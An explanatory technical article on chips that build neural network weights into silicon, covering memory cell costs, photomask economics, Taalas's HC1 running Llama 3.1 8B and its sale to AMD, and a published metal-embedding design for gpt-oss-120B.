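# Neural network weights fixed in silicon: what each parameter costs, and how a deployed model can be repaired

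## How chips store neural network weights

A neural network is a program that uses a large set of learned numbers, called weights or parameters, to turn an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output. Training sets the weights, which then normally stay the same until the operator replaces the model. On almost all hardware, the weights are data that a graphics processor (GPU), one of Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) or another general accelerator loads from memory, and the operator can load different ones later. A few designs instead build the weights into the chip during fabrication, as tiny electrical connections that are either present or absent. Nobody can rewrite the main weights of these fixed-weight chips after they leave the factory. The company Taalas has made such a chip, the HC1, for Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion weights.

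### Multiplying, adding and rounding

Most of the work in a neural network is one operation, the multiply-accumulate. A unit of the network takes a list of input numbers, multiplies each by its own weight and adds up the results:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

In gpt-oss-120B, a language model from OpenAI with about 120 billion weights, a typical sum of this kind has 2,880 terms, according to *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Many such sums side by side form a layer, whose weights make up a grid of numbers, or matrix. The model passes its intermediate results through dozens of layers.

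Developers commonly publish weights with 16 bits each. Quantisation rounds them to fewer bits, which loses some accuracy. Four bits allow only 16 different values, but they shrink an 8-billion-weight model from 16 gigabytes to 4. In their survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, Patel and Singh (2026) report that good methods reach three or four bits with minimal loss. Some models allow only the weights −1, 0 and +1, which take about 1.58 bits each. The circuit then needs no multiplication, because it only adds, subtracts or skips each input.

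Rounding also determines which model ends up in the chip. *Ankhdjet* (Pai, 2026) describes an open-source tool that turns three-valued models into chip layouts. Pai re-rounded the 16-bit weights that Microsoft published for its BitNet model, and about 32 million of the 2,084 million weights differed from Microsoft's own three-valued release. A fixed-weight chip holds one particular rounding, so a safety test of the 16-bit original does not test exactly the model in the chip.

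### Fetching the weights for every token

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It can process a user's whole prompt in one parallel pass, but it has to generate the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it. An ordinary model uses every weight to produce each new token. The fast memory inside a GPU is far too small to hold all the weights, so the GPU has to load them again for each token from HBM, the stacked memory chips beside the processor.

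For a single user, the number of tokens per second therefore cannot exceed the memory's bandwidth divided by the size of the weights. NVIDIA's B200 GPU reads its memory at 8 terabytes per second, so it can run a 4-gigabyte model at no more than 2,000 tokens per second. Patel and Singh put the limit for the same model at 838 tokens per second on the older H100 and 19 on a current flagship phone.

Faster arithmetic would not help. *LazyWeights* (2026) counts two operations per weight for each token, a multiplication and an addition. A 16-bit weight occupies two bytes, so with one user the chip performs one operation per byte fetched. An H100 can perform roughly 300 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, so its arithmetic units run at about a third of one per cent of their capacity. Fetching weights also takes far more energy than computing with them. In the survey's figures, which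 come from an older manufacturing process, reading 64 bits from off-chip memory takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, while an arithmetic operation on the chip takes only a few.

Real systems run even slower than their memory bandwidth allows. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured models of 7 to 8 billion weights serving one user at a time and found that the H100 reached only 27% of its peak bandwidth, while the much slower and cheaper L4 reached 81%.

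For operators of large services, batching is a cheaper remedy than new silicon. The GPU fetches each weight once and applies it to the current token of many users' requests, so with 100 requests in the batch, one pass over the weights yields 100 tokens. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, list batching among the software measures that make token generation less dependent on memory speed. But every request needs its own memory, and *SLIM* (2026) identifies GPU memory capacity as the final limit on batch size.

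The KV cache fills that memory. It stores intermediate results for all the text so far, so the model doesn't have to recompute them at every step. For Llama 3 8B, the cache takes up 537 megabytes at about 4,000 tokens and 17.2 gigabytes at 128,000, which is more than the 16-bit weights. Because the cache changes with every token, a fixed-weight chip needs writable memory for it too.

Batching also works less well for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a small selection of sub-networks called experts. In gpt-oss-120B, each token uses 4 of the 128 experts in a layer. Different users' tokens go to different experts, so a larger batch makes the GPU fetch more weights. *Cost-Aware cHBM-Array Accelerator for LLM Decoding* (2026) profiled this model on an H100 and found that the main arithmetic units stayed below 16% utilisation until enough tokens shared each expert. Any claimed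 advantage of a fixed-weight chip over a GPU therefore depends heavily on the GPU's batch size, and looks largest when the GPU serves a single user.

### Transistors per weight

Static RAM (SRAM) is the writable memory on the processor chip, and it normally uses six transistors (electrically controlled switches) to store each bit. Dynamic RAM (DRAM), the technology inside HBM, uses one transistor and one capacitor per bit. The capacitor holds a small charge that leaks away, so the memory must keep refreshing it. TSMC's *Memory*, an overview by the largest contract chipmaker, describes DRAM as smaller than SRAM but about ten times slower and generally on a separate chip.

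Mask ROM is read-only memory whose contents come from the patterns the factory uses to make the chip. It is a grid of wires with a place for a transistor at each crossing. In one common version, described in MSOE's university course slides *Memory* (2021), every crossing has a transistor, and the factory sets each bit by including or omitting a via, a small vertical metal plug that connects the transistor to the output wire. To read a row, the circuit puts a voltage on that row's select wire. The connected transistors pull their output wires down to ground, the other output wires stay high, and the pattern of high and low is the stored data.

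| Memory | One bit | One 4-bit weight | Rewritable |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRAM | 6 transistors | 24 transistors | Yes |
| DRAM, including HBM | 1 transistor and 1 capacitor | 4 transistor–capacitor pairs | Yes |
| Mask ROM | 1 transistor or less | 4 transistors or fewer | No |

Storing 8 billion 4-bit weights takes 192 billion transistors in SRAM or 32 billion in plain mask ROM, compared with 208 billion in an entire B200.

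A ROM can use fewer than one transistor per bit in two ways. The first is to have groups of bits share circuitry. *ROMA* (2025) proposes a ROM that does this and needs about a quarter of the usual number of transistors, but more wiring. The second is to store more than one bit in a single transistor, a technique Intel brought to market in 1980.

Intel's 8087 was a companion chip that did fractional arithmetic for early personal computers, and its internal instructions needed more ROM than the chip had room for. Ken Shirriff photographed one under a microscope and described Intel's solution in *Two bits per transistor*. An ordinary ROM cell either has a transistor or doesn't, but each cell in the 8087's ROM had either no transistor or a small, medium or large one. A wider transistor passes more current, so each cell produced one of four currents, which another circuit converted into one of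 four voltages. Three comparators checked that voltage against three reference levels, and a small logic circuit converted their outputs into two bits. A 4-bit weight stored this way would need two transistors.

The technique saved about 40% of the space rather than half, because the chip needed 24 comparators and the cells had to be somewhat larger to fit the different transistor sizes. The comparators had to distinguish voltages as little as a fifth of a volt apart. In a comment below Shirriff's article, someone who says he designed circuits for a sister chip with the same kind of ROM adds that it was slower to read, and that the next generation of one-bit cells was small enough to eliminate the advantage. The technique fell out of use in ROM but later returned in flash memory, where some products store four bits per cell.

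It is also being used again for neural networks. *Cramming More Weight Data Onto Compute-in-Memory Macros* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a working test chip that stores weights in single-transistor cells that each hold one of several levels. *BitROM* (2025) describes a paper design that stores two three-valued weights in one transistor, in a 65-nanometre process (chipmakers name manufacturing generations in nanometres, and smaller numbers are newer). Pai tried to adapt that cell to an older 130-nanometre process, but it was not worthwhile.

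### Why transistor counts mislead about area

The table counts only storage cells. A working memory block also needs circuits to select and read rows, wiring between the parts, and arithmetic circuits. In the test chip of Yin and colleagues, each bit takes 0.096 square micrometres, so cells covering the whole surface would hold about 10,400 kilobits per square millimetre. The complete block, including the arithmetic circuits, holds 3,984 kilobits per square millimetre.

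A ROM cell has a sixth as many transistors as an SRAM cell, but it takes up more than a sixth of the space. *TOM* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a read-only language-model chip, gives 4.30 megabytes per square millimetre for a standard ROM block in a 7-nanometre process. Its comparison implies about 2.7 for SRAM in the same process, so the ROM is only about 1.6 times as dense. (The paper's text assigns its two ratios to the wrong memories; they fit its own ROM figure only when swapped.) The ROM block is small, so its readout circuits take up a large share of the area, and foundries pack SRAM cells more tightly than almost anything else they make. Custom ROM can be denser. Storing 4 gigabytes of weights would take about 930 square millimetres of this standard ROM, compared with about 840 of TSMC's newest SRAM, which is made in a 2-nanometre process.

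Arithmetic circuits can take up more chip area than storage. One way to fix a weight in silicon is to give it its own circuit that multiplies only by that number. For 4-bit weights, Liu and colleagues put such a multiplier at 42.5 transistors on average, and at more than 200 with the addition included. A small matrix they laid out this way took 14.3 times the area of an SRAM holding the same weights. The SRAM area excludes the separate arithmetic units that a conventional chip would need, but those can serve many weights in turn.

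### Photomasks and the price of a change

A factory builds a chip in layers. It prints each layer's pattern onto a silicon wafer by shining light through a patterned plate called a photomask, or by reflecting light off it. Liu and colleagues count about 70 masks for a 5-nanometre design and price the full set at around $30 million. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet light, and masks for it cost five to eight times as much as ordinary ones.

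Masks are part of the non-recurring engineering (NRE) cost, which a company pays once per design. A $30 million mask set adds $30 to the cost of each chip if the company makes a million chips, and $30,000 if it makes a thousand. NVIDIA can make every H100 from the same masks because the customer supplies the model later, but the maker of a fixed-weight chip has to buy at least some new masks for every model.

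The reticle limit raises mask costs further for large models. A lithography machine can expose only about 26 by 33 millimetres (858 square millimetres) at a time, so a larger design has to be split up. The H100, at 814 square millimetres, is already close to the limit. Cerebras makes wafer-sized processors with few masks by printing the same pattern repeatedly, but that does not work if each area holds different weights. Liu and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss-120B would cover 176,000 square millimetres if every weight had its own multiply-and-add circuit. That area would require more than 200 different mask sets, costing about $6 billion.

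Designers get around this by confining the weights to a few layers and keeping all the others the same. They can then do a re-spin, a new fabrication run in which only some of the masks change. Taalas's HC1 needs two new masks for a new model. Liu and colleagues propose a design for gpt-oss-120B, spread over 16 chips that share 60 of their 70 masks. They estimate that the first version would cost $184 million and each re-spin with new weights $44.3 million. The weights sit in upper layers, which the factory prints late, so it could also save time by keeping half-finished wafers in stock. But a re-spin only makes new chips, so customers' machines keep running the old weights until someone removes the old chips.

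### What can stay writable

A fixed-architecture chip builds a network's structure into its circuits but leaves the weights replaceable. Etched's Sohu, for example, is built for the transformer, the layered structure that most current language models share. It may be useless for a new kind of network, but it can load a corrected version of the same model from a file.

Weights can be rewritable and still be fast to access. Groq keeps them in writable SRAM on the processor and uses no HBM. Each chip holds only about 230 megabytes, and Patel and Singh report that a 70-billion-weight model takes about 576 chips. Read-only storage fits more weights into the same area. As a compromise for data centres, Ma and Patterson propose stacks of flash memory with about ten times the capacity of HBM. Flash wears out if it is rewritten too often, but this matters little for weights that stay frozen while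 a model is in service, and the operator could still replace them.

A fixed-weight chip can also hold a small set of writable weights called an adapter. The usual kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller matrices, B and A. For a W of 4,096 by 4,096 and a typical adapter size (rank 16), B and A contain about 131,000 weights, compared with 16.8 million in W. A GPU can add BA to W before running the model, whereas the chip that Guan and colleagues designed takes an input x, computes Wx using the weights in its ROM and B(Ax) using those in its SRAM, and then adds the two results.

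## Taalas HC1: Llama 3.1 8B fixed in one chip

Taalas is a Toronto company that three former AMD employees founded in 2023, after working together at the AI chip company Tenstorrent. In February 2026 it presented its first chip, the HC1, which has Llama 3.1 8B built into its circuits, and opened a public chatbot that runs on it. Taalas calls the HC1 a technology demonstrator. The model was already old, since Meta had released it in mid-2024.

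A team of 24 developed the chip for $30 million, which heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* describes as very little for a chip of this size. Liu and colleagues estimate that a single set of 5-nanometre masks costs about the same.

### What the chip contains

TSMC makes the HC1 in its 6-nanometre process. The chip measures 815 square millimetres, close to the reticle limit, and has 53 billion transistors, about a quarter as many as NVIDIA's B200. In The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference*, Ljubisa Bajic, Taalas's co-founder and chief executive, says one card uses about 200 watts. A server with ten cards draws 2,500 watts, which leaves about 500 for its two ordinary processors and everything else. Other accounts give 250 watts per card, probably because they divide the server's total by ten.

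The chip's mask ROM holds the weights, and its SRAM holds the KV cache and any adapters. The chip has no HBM. Taalas argues that other chips need HBM, advanced packaging and liquid cooling because they separate memory from computation, and that putting both on one chip makes all three unnecessary.

Without HBM, the SRAM limits how much text the model can work with at once. At 16 bits per number, the KV cache of Llama 3.1 8B takes up about 131 kilobytes per token, or 6.3 million transistors of SRAM. A text of 2,000 tokens needs 12.6 billion transistors, and the 128,000 tokens that the model supports on a GPU would need about 825 billion, more than 15 times as many as the whole chip has. Using fewer bits per number would shrink the cache, but not nearly enough to fit 128,000 tokens. Taalas describes the context length as configurable, but the maximum must be much lower than that unless the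 card keeps part of the cache somewhere else.

### Transistors and area per weight

Llama 3.1 8B has 8.03 billion weights, so the HC1 has about 6.6 transistors and a tenth of a square micrometre per weight, or 9.9 million weights per square millimetre. These averages cover the whole chip, including the SRAM and the arithmetic circuits. By comparison, Liu and colleagues needed more than 200 transistors per weight when they gave every weight its own circuit for multiplying and adding.

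Bajic told The Next Platform that a single transistor in the ROM stores a 4-bit weight and also does the multiplication that goes with it. He said the method is fully digital and called it "just a clever trick that we don't want to broadcast".

If he is right, the weights need only about 8 billion transistors, which leaves 45 billion on the chip. Taalas keeps the design secret, so outsiders can only estimate what the rest do, but many of them are probably in SRAM. The company tested the chip with 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, and a 16-bit cache for that much text would take 12.6 billion transistors, as worked out above. A rank-16 adapter for all the matrices in the model's layers has about 42 million weights, which would take another 4 billion.

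The chip also has to add up the products, which Bajic's claim does not cover. Giving each weight its own adder would take far too many transistors, but many weights can share one. At 17,000 tokens per second, the chip has 59 microseconds per token. Assuming a 1 gigahertz clock, that is 59,000 cycles, so the chip needs to process about 136,000 weights per cycle. A token passes through the model's 32 layers one at a time. If each layer has its own 136,000 adders, at 200 transistors each, the adders take about 0.9 billion transistors in total.

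Other circuits select the rows of the ROM and carry signals across the chip. The chip also needs some ordinary multipliers for attention, the step in which the model compares the current token with the earlier ones in its cache. Both numbers in those multiplications change as the model runs, so neither can be built into the circuit.

This budget totals roughly 26 billion transistors, plus those other circuits, and fits easily within 53 billion. A design with ordinary ROM would also fit easily, since the HC1 stores most of its weights in about 3 bits and some in 6.

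| How the chip might store 8.03 billion weights | Transistors for storage | Left from 53 billion |
|---|---|---|
| One transistor per weight, as Bajic claims | 8 billion | 45 billion |
| Plain mask ROM, 3 bits per weight | 24 billion | 29 billion |
| Plain mask ROM, 6 bits per weight | 48 billion | 5 billion |
| SRAM, 3 bits per weight | 145 billion | None |

The transistor count therefore rules out SRAM for the weights, but it doesn't confirm the one-transistor claim.

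The chip's area is better evidence. At 3 bits each, the weights take up 3.0 gigabytes. They would cover about 700 square millimetres in the standard 7-nanometre ROM that Guan and colleagues describe, and SRAM for the 2,000-token cache and the adapter would cover about 130 more. The total of about 830 square millimetres exceeds the HC1's 815, even without arithmetic circuits. TSMC's 6-nanometre process is a slightly denser version of its 7-nanometre one, so the comparison is close, but Taalas has probably built a ROM denser than the standard kind. Bajic said that his engineers drew much of the chip by hand, transistor by transistor.

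Taalas also claims "DRAM-level density", but the chip as a whole is less dense than DRAM. The published numbers work out to between 30 and 59 megabits of weights per square millimetre of chip, depending on how many weights have 6 bits, while current DRAM chips hold 200 or more. The claim could still be true of the ROM cells alone.

### How one transistor could store a weight and multiply by it

The Next Platform counted 14 Taalas patent filings. Two applications published in 2025 suggest how the chip might work. *Large Parameter Set Computation Accelerator Using Memory with Parameter Encoding* describes multiplier circuits that produce a set of results, memory cells that store addresses representing weight values, and a circuit that selects the result for each address. *Mask Programmable ROM Using Shared Connections* describes a ROM whose transistors share wires and hold several bits each.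 The explanation below is inferred from these applications, and Taalas has not confirmed that the HC1 works this way.

The idea depends on how few different values a 4-bit weight can have. In a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the chip has to multiply each input number by 4,096 weights. But those weights have only 16 possible values, so there are only 16 possible products, and the chip can calculate all of them in advance. It would then work as follows:

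1. An input number arrives, for example 5. Suppose that the 16 possible weights are the whole numbers from −8 to 7.
2. A small bank of multipliers calculates all 16 products: −40, −35, −30 and so on up to 35.
3. The bank puts each product on its own wire, and the 16 wires run past all the weights that this input has to be multiplied by.
4. Each weight is a transistor that the factory has connected to one of the 16 wires. A weight of 3 has its connection on the wire that carries 15.
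5. When the chip selects that transistor, it passes 15 on to an adder, which adds it to the products from the other inputs.

In this scheme, each transistor stores a 4-bit weight through the position of its connection, which is one of 16 possibilities. An ordinary mask ROM records only whether a connection exists, which is 1 bit. The wire that the transistor connects to already carries the correct product, so the transistor doesn't have to calculate it.

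For the whole matrix, the chip calculates 16 products for each of the 4,096 inputs, or about 65,500 instead of 16.8 million, a 256-fold reduction. The reduction shrinks quickly as weights get more bits. An 8-bit weight has 256 possible values, so the chip would have to run 256 wires past every weight and would reduce multiplications only 16-fold. This would explain why Taalas uses such coarse weights.

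Multiplying an 8-bit input by a 4-bit weight gives a product of up to 12 bits, but a transistor can pass on only one signal at a time. The bank could send the bits one after another, taking 12 clock cycles per weight. This is slow, but many weights can be processed at the same time, and the estimate above allows tens of thousands of cycles per token. Alternatively, the ROM transistor might only store the address, with a shared circuit making the selection. The first patent fits this version better, because it describes the selection circuit as a separate part. "One transistor" would then be an undercount, because each weight would also use a share of the selection circuit.

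The principle of reusing results is not specific to Taalas. Ahadi, Modarressi and Daneshtalab (2025) propose an accelerator, AxLLM, that does so because quantisation makes the same weight values recur often. In a fixed-weight chip, selecting the result for each weight takes almost no resources, because the factory makes the selection once, with a piece of metal.

### Three-bit weights and lower quality

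Bajic spoke of 4-bit weights, but according to heise online, the HC1 uses Taalas's own 3-bit format for some weights and 6 bits for others. Three bits allow 8 values instead of 16, so the scheme above would need half as many wires. A 6-bit weight could be stored in two 3-bit cells, with the chip shifting one cell's product by three binary places before adding it to the other's.

Taalas admits that the quantisation makes the model worse than it is on a GPU at higher precision. A contractor who worked on quantisation and evaluation for Taalas writes in The Weekly Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* that using 3 to 6 bits is very aggressive for Llama 3.1 and "clearly impacts model quality". He had little reason to exaggerate. Neither he nor heise online gives a benchmark score, so the size of the loss is unclear. He also calls better quantisation the easy part of the next version. Patel and Singh's survey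 gives this some support, since it found little loss at three or four bits with good methods.

If someone finds a better way to round Llama 3.1 8B to 3 bits, a GPU operator can download the new file the same day. In the HC1, the rounded weights are fixed in the chip. An adapter might recover some of the quality lost to rounding, but changing the main weights requires making a new chip.

Rounding this coarse could also affect how reliably the model refuses dangerous requests, so someone would have to test the 3-bit version separately, ideally in simulation before Taalas orders the masks.

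### Two new masks, two months

To put a different model into the chip, Taalas changes two of its layers. The Next Platform describes them as metal layers, the wiring that the factory adds above the transistors. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) puts the total at more than 100 layers. A chip of this generation has only about 15 metal layers, so the larger number must refer to masks, though some press accounts describe it as 100 metal layers. Most of the masks print the transistors and the connections between layers, and some fine layers need more than one mask.

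Two masks can be enough if the HC1's ROM stores its data in the vias or wiring above the transistors. Chips for different models are then identical until the factory reaches those layers. MSOE's course slides *ROM* (2021) also describe a diffusion ROM, in which the factory sets a bit by leaving out part of the transistor itself. This happens early in production, so changing the data would require starting over with new wafers.

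The Next Platform reports that customers can go from a finished set of weights to working cards in two months. SiliconANGLE instead gives two months as the time to tape-out, when a company hands its finished design to the factory for manufacturing. A factory typically needs a day or more for each mask layer, so a chip with 100 layers takes over three months from a blank wafer. Two months for the whole process is realistic only if TSMC stocks wafers that are already finished up to the layers with the weights. This may be part of what Taalas calls its "foundry-optimal workflow".

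Both figures come from the company and can't be checked against the HC1, because it was the first chip of its kind and all its masks were new. A second model on the same base design would test them. Taalas planned one for spring 2026, a medium-sized model that reasons step by step before answering. SiliconANGLE's August article mentions only Llama 3.1 8B as having run on a Taalas chip.

The masks are cheap by industry standards. Liu and colleagues estimate that 70 masks cost $30 million, or about $430,000 each. At that price, two would cost less than $1 million, and they would probably cost less in an older process. Paresh Kharya, Taalas's vice president of products, told The Next Platform that training a model costs 100 times as much as having it made into chips in reasonable numbers.

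However, two masks are enough only for a model that fits on one chip. A larger model has to be divided among several chips, and each needs its own two masks because it holds different weights. The Next Platform guesses that DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion weights, would need about 35 Taalas cards. Each new version of the model would then require about 70 new masks. At the same average price, they would cost about $30 million, as much as a complete set of masks for an ordinary chip.

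### 17,000 tokens per second for one user

Taalas reports that the HC1 generates more than 17,000 tokens per second for a single user. The figures for other hardware running the same model are far lower:

| Hardware | Tokens per second for one user | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H200 | 230 | NVIDIA |
| NVIDIA B200 | 353 | Taalas |
| Groq | 609 | Artificial Analysis |
| SambaNova | 916 | Artificial Analysis |
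| Cerebras | 1,936 to 1,981 | Artificial Analysis |
| HC1, laboratory test | 16,960 | Taalas |
| HC1, public chatbot | 15,000 to 16,000 | Outside users, from the chatbot's display |

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, did not test the HC1. The last row is the closest to an outside measurement. heise online reached almost 16,000 tokens per second with the public chatbot. CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* reports 15,000 to 16,000 on typical questions. When its reviewer asked for a 100-page book, the chatbot produced a 14-chapter outline in 0.064 seconds. Both publications relied on the rate that the chatbot displayed. Still, a thousand tokens visibly appear at once, so an error large enough to change the comparison with GPUs would be hard to hide.

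The speed is also plausible given the design. To produce 17,000 tokens per second, the HC1 has to use all 3 gigabytes of weights 17,000 times per second, equivalent to a memory bandwidth of 51 terabytes per second. A B200 reads its HBM at 8 terabytes per second, so no software improvement could make a single B200 run the same 3-bit model this fast for one user by ordinary token-by-token generation.

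But the table exaggerates the advantage of fixed weights. Memory bandwidth would limit the B200 to about 500 tokens per second with 16-bit weights and 2,000 with 4-bit weights, so the measured 353 is about what one would expect at 16 bits. The HC1 is 48 times as fast as the B200 in the table, but only about 8 times as fast as the B200's theoretical 4-bit limit. Much of the gap in the table probably comes from the HC1's coarser weights, which a GPU can use too.

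### Why speed for one user is not cost per token

A GPU usually serves many users in one batch, so its total output can be far higher than the speed each user gets. If a B200 could keep up 353 tokens per second for 48 users at once, it would produce about 17,000 in total, as many as an HC1. In practice it would slow down, because it also has to read every user's KV cache. With 16-bit weights and the text lengths in Taalas's test, it would need a batch of roughly 100 to 200 users to match the HC1. Each user would get about 80 to 150 tokens per second, which is still faster than people read.

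For a service with enough users, then, one HC1 and one B200 may produce similar numbers of tokens. The HC1 would produce more if it can process different users' tokens in different layers at the same time. It would still use less power, about 200 watts compared with up to 1,000 for the B200, and it doesn't need expensive HBM. But this fivefold energy saving is much smaller than the 48-fold difference in speed, which matters most to users who need a long answer immediately.

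Even they will not always notice the full difference. Techzine's *Why etching LLMs into silicon won't remove the biggest bottleneck* points out that AI agents, which carry out tasks with the help of other software, spend part of their time waiting for web pages and databases. If an agent generates 1,000 tokens and then waits half a second for a database, the task takes 3.3 seconds at the B200's single-user speed and about 0.56 seconds on the HC1. The agent finishes six times as fast, even though the HC1 generates tokens 48 times as fast.

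The Weekly Kaitchup puts the cost of the HC1 at $0.0075 per million tokens and compares this with the $0.10 that Cerebras charged for the same model. The two figures may not be comparable, because Cerebras's is a price, which has to cover idle machines, staff and profit, while Taalas had not announced a price at the time. An HC1 that runs at full speed all year produces about 536 billion tokens, which would cost about $4,000 at $0.0075 per million. Electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour would account for roughly $200 of that. Nearly all the rest has to pay for the hardware, which costs the same whether or not anyone uses it. If the chip is busy only a tenth of the time, the cost rises to about $0.07 per million tokens, close to Cerebras's price.

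A fixed-weight chip is also harder to keep busy. When demand for one model falls, a GPU operator can load another, but an HC1 operator has to wait for demand for Llama 3.1 8B to recover.

### HC2 and the sale to AMD

Taalas's second generation, the HC2, is supposed to hold about 20 billion weights per chip, which would be 2.5 times the density of the HC1 if the chips are the same size. It is also meant to use a standard 4-bit floating-point format, which should reduce the loss of quality. Kharya said that even models with trillions of weights would need only "few tens of chips". This is somewhat optimistic, because at 20 billion per chip, one trillion weights would take 50 chips and two trillion would take 100.

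Taalas has simulated a system of this kind running DeepSeek R1. It produced about 12,000 tokens per second per user at 7.6 cents per million tokens, according to The Weekly Kaitchup. In February, the company planned to deploy the HC2 by the end of the year with a model close to the best then available.

On 6 August 2026, AMD, NVIDIA's main competitor in GPUs, announced that it had agreed to buy Taalas. *US chip giant AMD to acquire Taalas* (Scott, 2026) reported that AMD had not disclosed the price and that the purchase still needed regulatory approval. According to *AMD buys Taalas to advance AI inference* (Davison, 2026), AMD's reasoning is that running AI models is one of the fastest-growing parts of the market and is becoming more specialised. Vamsi Boppana, who heads AMD's AI group, said the company wanted to offer customers "the right compute solutions for every AI workload". Bajic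 said AMD would give Taalas the scale and engineering resources to develop its technology faster.

AMD completed the purchase on 17 November, according to the Korean news report *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (박, 2026). The report, citing AMD's quarterly filing, gives the price as about $2.9 billion in cash and shares, of which up to $1.4 billion depends on certain conditions. Even the unconditional $1.5 billion is about seven times what investors had put into Taalas. AMD evidently takes the technology seriously, though making so much of the price conditional suggests that it is not yet sure what the technology will deliver.

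AMD plans to include Taalas's technology in its future accelerators and to sell systems that combine it with AMD's Instinct GPUs, Epyc processors and Helios server racks. Customers would program these systems through ROCm, AMD's software for GPUs. This would reduce the main disadvantage of fixed weights, because if a model in a Taalas chip proved faulty, the operator could switch the chip off and run a corrected version on the GPUs in the same rack, more slowly and at higher cost, until new chips arrived.

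## The hardwired design for gpt-oss-120B

Taalas has a working chip but keeps its circuits secret. In August 2025, Liu and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences published the circuits of a design that fixes gpt-oss-120B in 16 chips, but they have not made the chips. They wrote the logic, laid out the main parts for a 5-nanometre process with commercial design software, and simulated the complete system to estimate its speed. They revised the paper in January 2026, lowering the estimated cost of the first chips by between a third and two thirds and leaving the speed and chip area unchanged.

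### One circuit per weight

A multiply-and-add circuit takes more than 200 transistors, so giving each of the 120 billion weights its own would take over 24 trillion. A 5-nanometre process fits about 138 million transistors into a square millimetre. From this, Liu and colleagues estimate that the circuits would cover 176,000 square millimetres and the masks would cost $6 billion.

Multiplication accounts for little of this. An ordinary multiplier has to handle any pair of numbers, but a constant multiplier always multiplies by the same number, so designers can leave out most of the circuit. For example, multiplying a binary number by 2 moves its digits one place to the left, as multiplying by 10 does in decimal. A chip can do that without any transistors, by connecting each wire one position further along.

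The 4-bit format of gpt-oss-120B allows only eight sizes of weight: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. A weight of 0 needs no multiplier, and 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 need only shifted wires. The other three (1.5, 3 and 6) are each 3 times a power of two, so they need one addition. To multiply x by 3, for example, the circuit adds x and 2x. This is why Liu and colleagues arrive at an average of only 42.5 transistors for a constant multiplier. Most of the other 160 or so transistors add up the products, so a hardwired design also has to use fewer transistors for addition.

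### Metal-embedding

Liu and colleagues' solution, which they call metal-embedding, depends on doing the sum in a different order. A typical output of the model depends on 2,880 inputs, but their weights have only 16 possible values, so on average 180 inputs share each value. The circuit can add those inputs together first and multiply the total once:

y = v₁ × (sum of the inputs with weight v₁) + … + v₁₆ × (sum of the inputs with weight v₁₆)

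A circuit that computes one output this way is a hardwired neuron. It works as follows:

1. The neuron has 16 regions, one for each weight value.
2. A metal wire takes each input to the region for its weight. The weight exists only as the destination of this wire.
3. The inputs arrive one binary digit at a time, so in each clock cycle every wire carries either a 0 or a 1.
4. Each region counts how many of its wires carry a 1.
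5. Each region multiplies its count by its weight value, using a single constant multiplier.
6. The neuron adds up the products from all the regions. It repeats this for every binary digit and adds the results, giving each digit twice the value of the one before.

Suppose that a neuron has four inputs, 5, 3, 6 and 2, with weights 3, −1, 3 and 2. The ordinary method gives 15 − 3 + 18 + 4 = 34. In metal-embedding, the wires for 5 and 6 go to the region for weight 3, the wire for 3 goes to the region for −1, and the wire for 2 goes to the region for 2. In binary, the four inputs are 101, 011, 110 and 010. The neuron reads them from the right:

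| Clock cycle | Ones in region 3 | Ones in region −1 | Ones in region 2 | Sum of products | Value of the digit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 − 1 + 0 = 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 − 1 + 2 = 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 − 0 + 0 = 6 | 4 | 24 |

The results add up to 34, as before. With four inputs the method saves almost nothing, but with 2,880 inputs the neuron needs 16 multipliers instead of 2,880, and most of its adders only count single digits. The method is slower because an 8-bit input takes eight clock cycles to arrive. The delay is acceptable because all the neurons in a layer work at once.

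To change the second weight from −1 to 2, the factory would run the second wire to a different region, without changing the transistors. The output would become 43. Taalas's patents suggest a related technique that reverses the order, multiplying before selecting.

The model's number format complicates this. *GPT-OSS Performance Optimizations on NVIDIA Blackwell* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, identifies the format as MXFP4, which gives each block of 32 weights its own scale factor. Two weights with the same four bits can therefore represent different numbers if they belong to different blocks, so their inputs can't simply share a region. The designers could shift the inputs to compensate. They could also round all the weights again to a common scale, but the chip would then contain a slightly different model from the one OpenAI tested.

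### A common base for 16 chips

Metal-embedding saves on masks only if every chip can have the same transistors. But the size of the region a neuron needs for a value such as 0.5 depends on how many of its weights have that value. Liu and colleagues therefore divide the counting circuits into slices that take 32 inputs each, and use the upper wiring to assign slices to regions. Ninety slices would hold 2,880 inputs, but each neuron has 106, which leaves room for a partly empty slice in each of the 16 regions, so any set of weights fits.

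All 16 chips are identical up to the seventh metal layer. The weights are in the connections and wiring above it, up to layer 11, which require ten masks specific to each chip. Liu and colleagues note that none of these ten needs extreme ultraviolet light, so the most expensive masks are among the 60 that all the chips share. The 16 chips need 220 masks in total, compared with 1,120 for 16 unrelated chips.

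The wiring that holds the weights filled less than 70% of the available space in the layout, even at its densest point. The circuit could run at 1 gigahertz, and the layout passed the standard software checks that it follows the factory's rules and matches the intended logic. These checks make it likely that a factory could produce the chip, but they give little information about how many chips on each wafer would work.

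Liu and colleagues laid out a small matrix with 1,024 inputs and 128 outputs both ways. With one circuit per weight, the matrix took up 14.3 times the area of an SRAM holding the same weights. With metal-embedding, it took up 0.95 times the area of that SRAM, including the arithmetic circuits, a 15-fold reduction.

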